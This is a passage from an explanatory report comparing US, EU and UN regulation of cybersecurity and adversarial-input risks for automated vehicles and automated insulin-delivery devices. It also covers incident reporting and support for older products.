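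Most of NHTSA's other proposals in 2026 concern equipment for vehicles without human controls. It has proposed exempting these vehicles from requirements for gear displays, windscreen wipers and brake pedals. In October it proposed lighting specifications that include cyan lights (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*). Other drivers would be able to see from the lights that no person is at the wheel. So would attackers, but robotaxis are already easy to recognise.

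The brake proposal would keep the existing stopping distances for driverless cars. According to Inside Global Tech, NHTSA treats whether the software brakes at the right moment as "an independent question." A car could therefore meet the brake standard and still make an emergency stop for an obstacle that isn't there.

NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance mentions altered road signs and lidar spoofing as risks that manufacturers should consider, but it is voluntary. The agency also proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for automated vehicles, but withdrew it on 26 June 2026. Companies' comments suggested that few would take part, and safety advocates thought a voluntary programme was too weak. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill still pending in Congress in June 2026, would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles.

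### US law on medical devices

Medical devices have stricter federal security rules than cars. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act became law in December 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025). It applies when a company asks the FDA to clear or approve a "cyber device", meaning one that has software, can connect to the internet, and could be vulnerable to attack. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance* calls the FDA's definition expansive. The agency's interpretation can include an insulin pump that connects only by Bluetooth, since the pump may reach the internet through a phone.

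The company has to do three main things:

- Plan how it will find and fix weaknesses after sale, and how outside researchers can report them.
- Maintain procedures that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and provide updates.
- List the device's software components, including open-source ones.

These duties would have helped with the radio attacks on older pumps, but they don't specifically require a company to find out whether false readings can make its controller order an overdose.

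The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), explains how companies can meet the law. It replaced a version from June 2025, but DLA Piper (2026) describes the changes as minor, made to match a new rule on quality management. The recommendations are non-binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out, although a company that ignores them will probably face more questions. The recommendations include threat modelling and penetration testing, in which testers are authorised to attack a device. Penetration testing produces good evidence about how attackers could get into a device, but much less about what its dosing model does with a false input.

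Two other FDA documents deal more directly with this problem. Draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and model evasion (the use of adversarial inputs) among the threats to consider. Guidance from 2023 on closed-loop devices covers sensor errors, fallback modes and tests with simulated patients, but treats sensor errors mainly as faults rather than attacks. Neither document is binding. A manufacturer that followed both could test its whole control loop with readings chosen by an attacker, much as Bird and colleagues did in their laboratory.

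### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's binding Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems such as automated insulin delivery in Class III, the highest risk class, so an independent body has to assess them before sale. Niu and Lam note that none of the regulation's provisions is labelled "cybersecurity". But its first annex requires manufacturers to protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could keep them from working as intended. This requirement clearly covers a forged radio message, but it probably doesn't cover an attack that manipulates a person's glucose through food, because the attacker hasn't accessed the device.

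Niu and Lam also list the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, among the rules relevant to insulin systems. This seems wrong for the devices themselves, because the Act exempts products covered by the Medical Device Regulation. It also exempts vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation.

The EU AI Act covers attempts to deceive AI more explicitly than any of the laws above. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have protection, where appropriate, against data poisoning and adversarial inputs. It doesn't specify a test for this protection or a maximum success rate for attacks. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

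A neural network that calculates insulin doses would count as high-risk AI, so its manufacturer would need evidence about adversarial inputs to meet these duties. A conventional PID controller probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because people wrote its rules, so its manufacturer wouldn't need that evidence. Yet both controllers can cause an overdose in response to the same false reading. The duties may change before they take effect. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act that covers cars, where the duties don't apply directly.

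The European Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle approval rules, with no fixed date for doing so. Until the Commission acts, carmakers in Europe have no direct duty under Article 15 of the Act to protect their recognition software from deceptive signs.

### Flexible rules or mandatory tests

Flexible rules suit products that differ widely and change quickly. A lidar-equipped robotaxi and a camera-only car have different weaknesses, so one set of attacks wouldn't test them equally well. NHTSA found that fixed conditions were often impractical for vehicles exempted from its standards, because the vehicles' capabilities could change greatly over their lifetime. It now revises the operating conditions as the software develops. AAMVA (2026), the association of American state vehicle regulators, also supported the UN draft's preference for performance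 requirements over prescriptive ones.

Flexibility is especially useful against attackers because they adapt. If a regulator published 20 deceptive signs and required every car to resist them, manufacturers could train their models on those 20, and attackers would then use a different sign. A safety case requires the manufacturer to explain why a defence would work against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

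A weakness of safety cases is that the company that wants to sell the product usually writes them. Mitra and colleagues found that most of the FDA summaries they reviewed fell short on security risk assessment. Public summaries leave out much of what companies submit, so the real assessments may be better, but outsiders can't tell. Mandatory tests would make products easier to compare. They would also let manufacturers "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, as Morrison told Bloomberg in an interview published by Claims Journal.

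US regulations already set minimum accuracy rates in clinical studies for glucose sensors used in automated dosing systems. They also allow no reading above 180 mg/dL when blood glucose is below 70, and no reading below 70 when it is above 180. Either error could easily lead to a dangerous dose. However, the studies test sensors that nobody is attacking, and passing them before sale doesn't prevent later production faults like those in Abbott's recalled sensors.

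US law makes an attack test harder to write for cars, because a federal vehicle standard must be objective and a manufacturer must be able to check that its vehicle complies. The most realistic test, in which experts try any attack they can think of, doesn't meet these requirements because two teams could reach different results with the same car.

A regulator could avoid this problem by specifying the false data instead of the attack. For example, the test could add 15 metres to the distance that one sensor reports, have the car in front brake, and check whether the two vehicles collide. An insulin test could raise every glucose reading by 90 mg/dL for six hours and record the lowest actual glucose level in a standard set of virtual patients. Such tests don't depend on the testers' skill, and they measure physical harm. They would also work for both PID controllers and neural networks.

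This would not show how easily an attacker could produce the false data, so manufacturers would need a safety case too. Requiring both seems better than choosing one. The tests would set a minimum that every company had to meet, whatever its safety case argued, and the safety case would cover attacks outside the tests. Choosing the numbers would be difficult. If the false distance is too small, passing the test means little, and if it is so large that no car can pass, the regulator has effectively banned the technology. The UN rules could develop in this direction. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls them the beginning of an evolving framework.

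### Updates after sale

An update can fix a weakness, but the evidence in a safety case usually comes from the old software. UN Regulation 156, which accompanies Regulation 155, requires manufacturers to have an approved process for updates and to check whether each update affects the vehicle's approval. Under section 524B, makers of medical devices must fix known unacceptable weaknesses on a reasonable regular schedule and critical ones as soon as possible.

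The FDA can also authorise future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. A company could use one to retrain a dosing model without submitting a new application each time, which would help patients get improvements sooner. But if an attacker poisoned the new training data, the altered model could reach patients without another FDA review. The plan should therefore require tests on separate, trusted data before each release.

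### Incident reports

Most reporting rules depend on someone noticing harm. An NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. From June through December 2025, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its contact with companies under the current version of the order had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls. In March, NHTSA (2026) asked for permission to collect the reports for three more years, and it is working on a permanent rule.

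These reports would miss many attacks. If a car stops for a false sign and nothing hits it, there is no crash to report. The UN rules require wider monitoring, but the details may leave a similar gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to make companies report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, even if nobody has compromised the unit yet. The same proposal would remove manipulation of the driving system's control channel from the list of reportable incidents. A deceptive sign leaves every control unit intact, so a company might decide it doesn't have to report the attack.

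In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. They have five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. The EU generally allows up to 15 days for serious incidents and 10 for deaths, but all these deadlines help only if someone suspects that the device was involved.

Better records would make such attacks easier to find. The UN rules already require cars to store safety-relevant data. If that data included camera images from before an unexplained stop, investigators could look for a deceptive sign. An insulin system could keep the original sensor readings alongside the values the controller used, so that investigators could later see any difference. The system would have to protect both records, since an attacker could otherwise change them to match.

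### Products too old to patch

New security laws protect old products least, though these are often the most vulnerable. Section 524B covers applications submitted since March 2023 and doesn't require a company to redesign a pump it was already selling. Regulation 155 doesn't require carmakers to add its protections to cars sold before it applied. Regulators can still seek a recall, as they did with Medtronic's older pumps, but a recall may require replacing the hardware.

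Someone has to pay for fixes to older vehicles and devices. In the United States, a carmaker doesn't have to provide a free recall repair if the first buyer bought the car more than 15 years earlier. Insulin pumps are usually under warranty for a much shorter time, often four years, and some people keep using them for longer because a replacement is expensive or they prefer the old model. The manufacturer may also have closed or no longer have engineers who understand the software.

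When no patch is available, owners can turn off the vulnerable feature, as Medtronic advised users of its remote controllers to do. A network provider may also be able to block the attack from outside, as happened with the Jeep. When a mobile network shuts down, older cars that depend on it stop receiving updates and can no longer be attacked from long range over that network, although short-range weaknesses remain.

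Manufacturers could plan for the end of support before they sell a product. When support ends, an insulin pump could stop accepting radio commands but continue to deliver background insulin and doses that the user enters by hand. A car with driver assistance could switch off automatic steering and remain an ordinary car. A robotaxi without a steering wheel has no such fallback, so its operator would have to take it off the road. That is easier to arrange than recalling privately owned cars, because one company usually controls the whole fleet.
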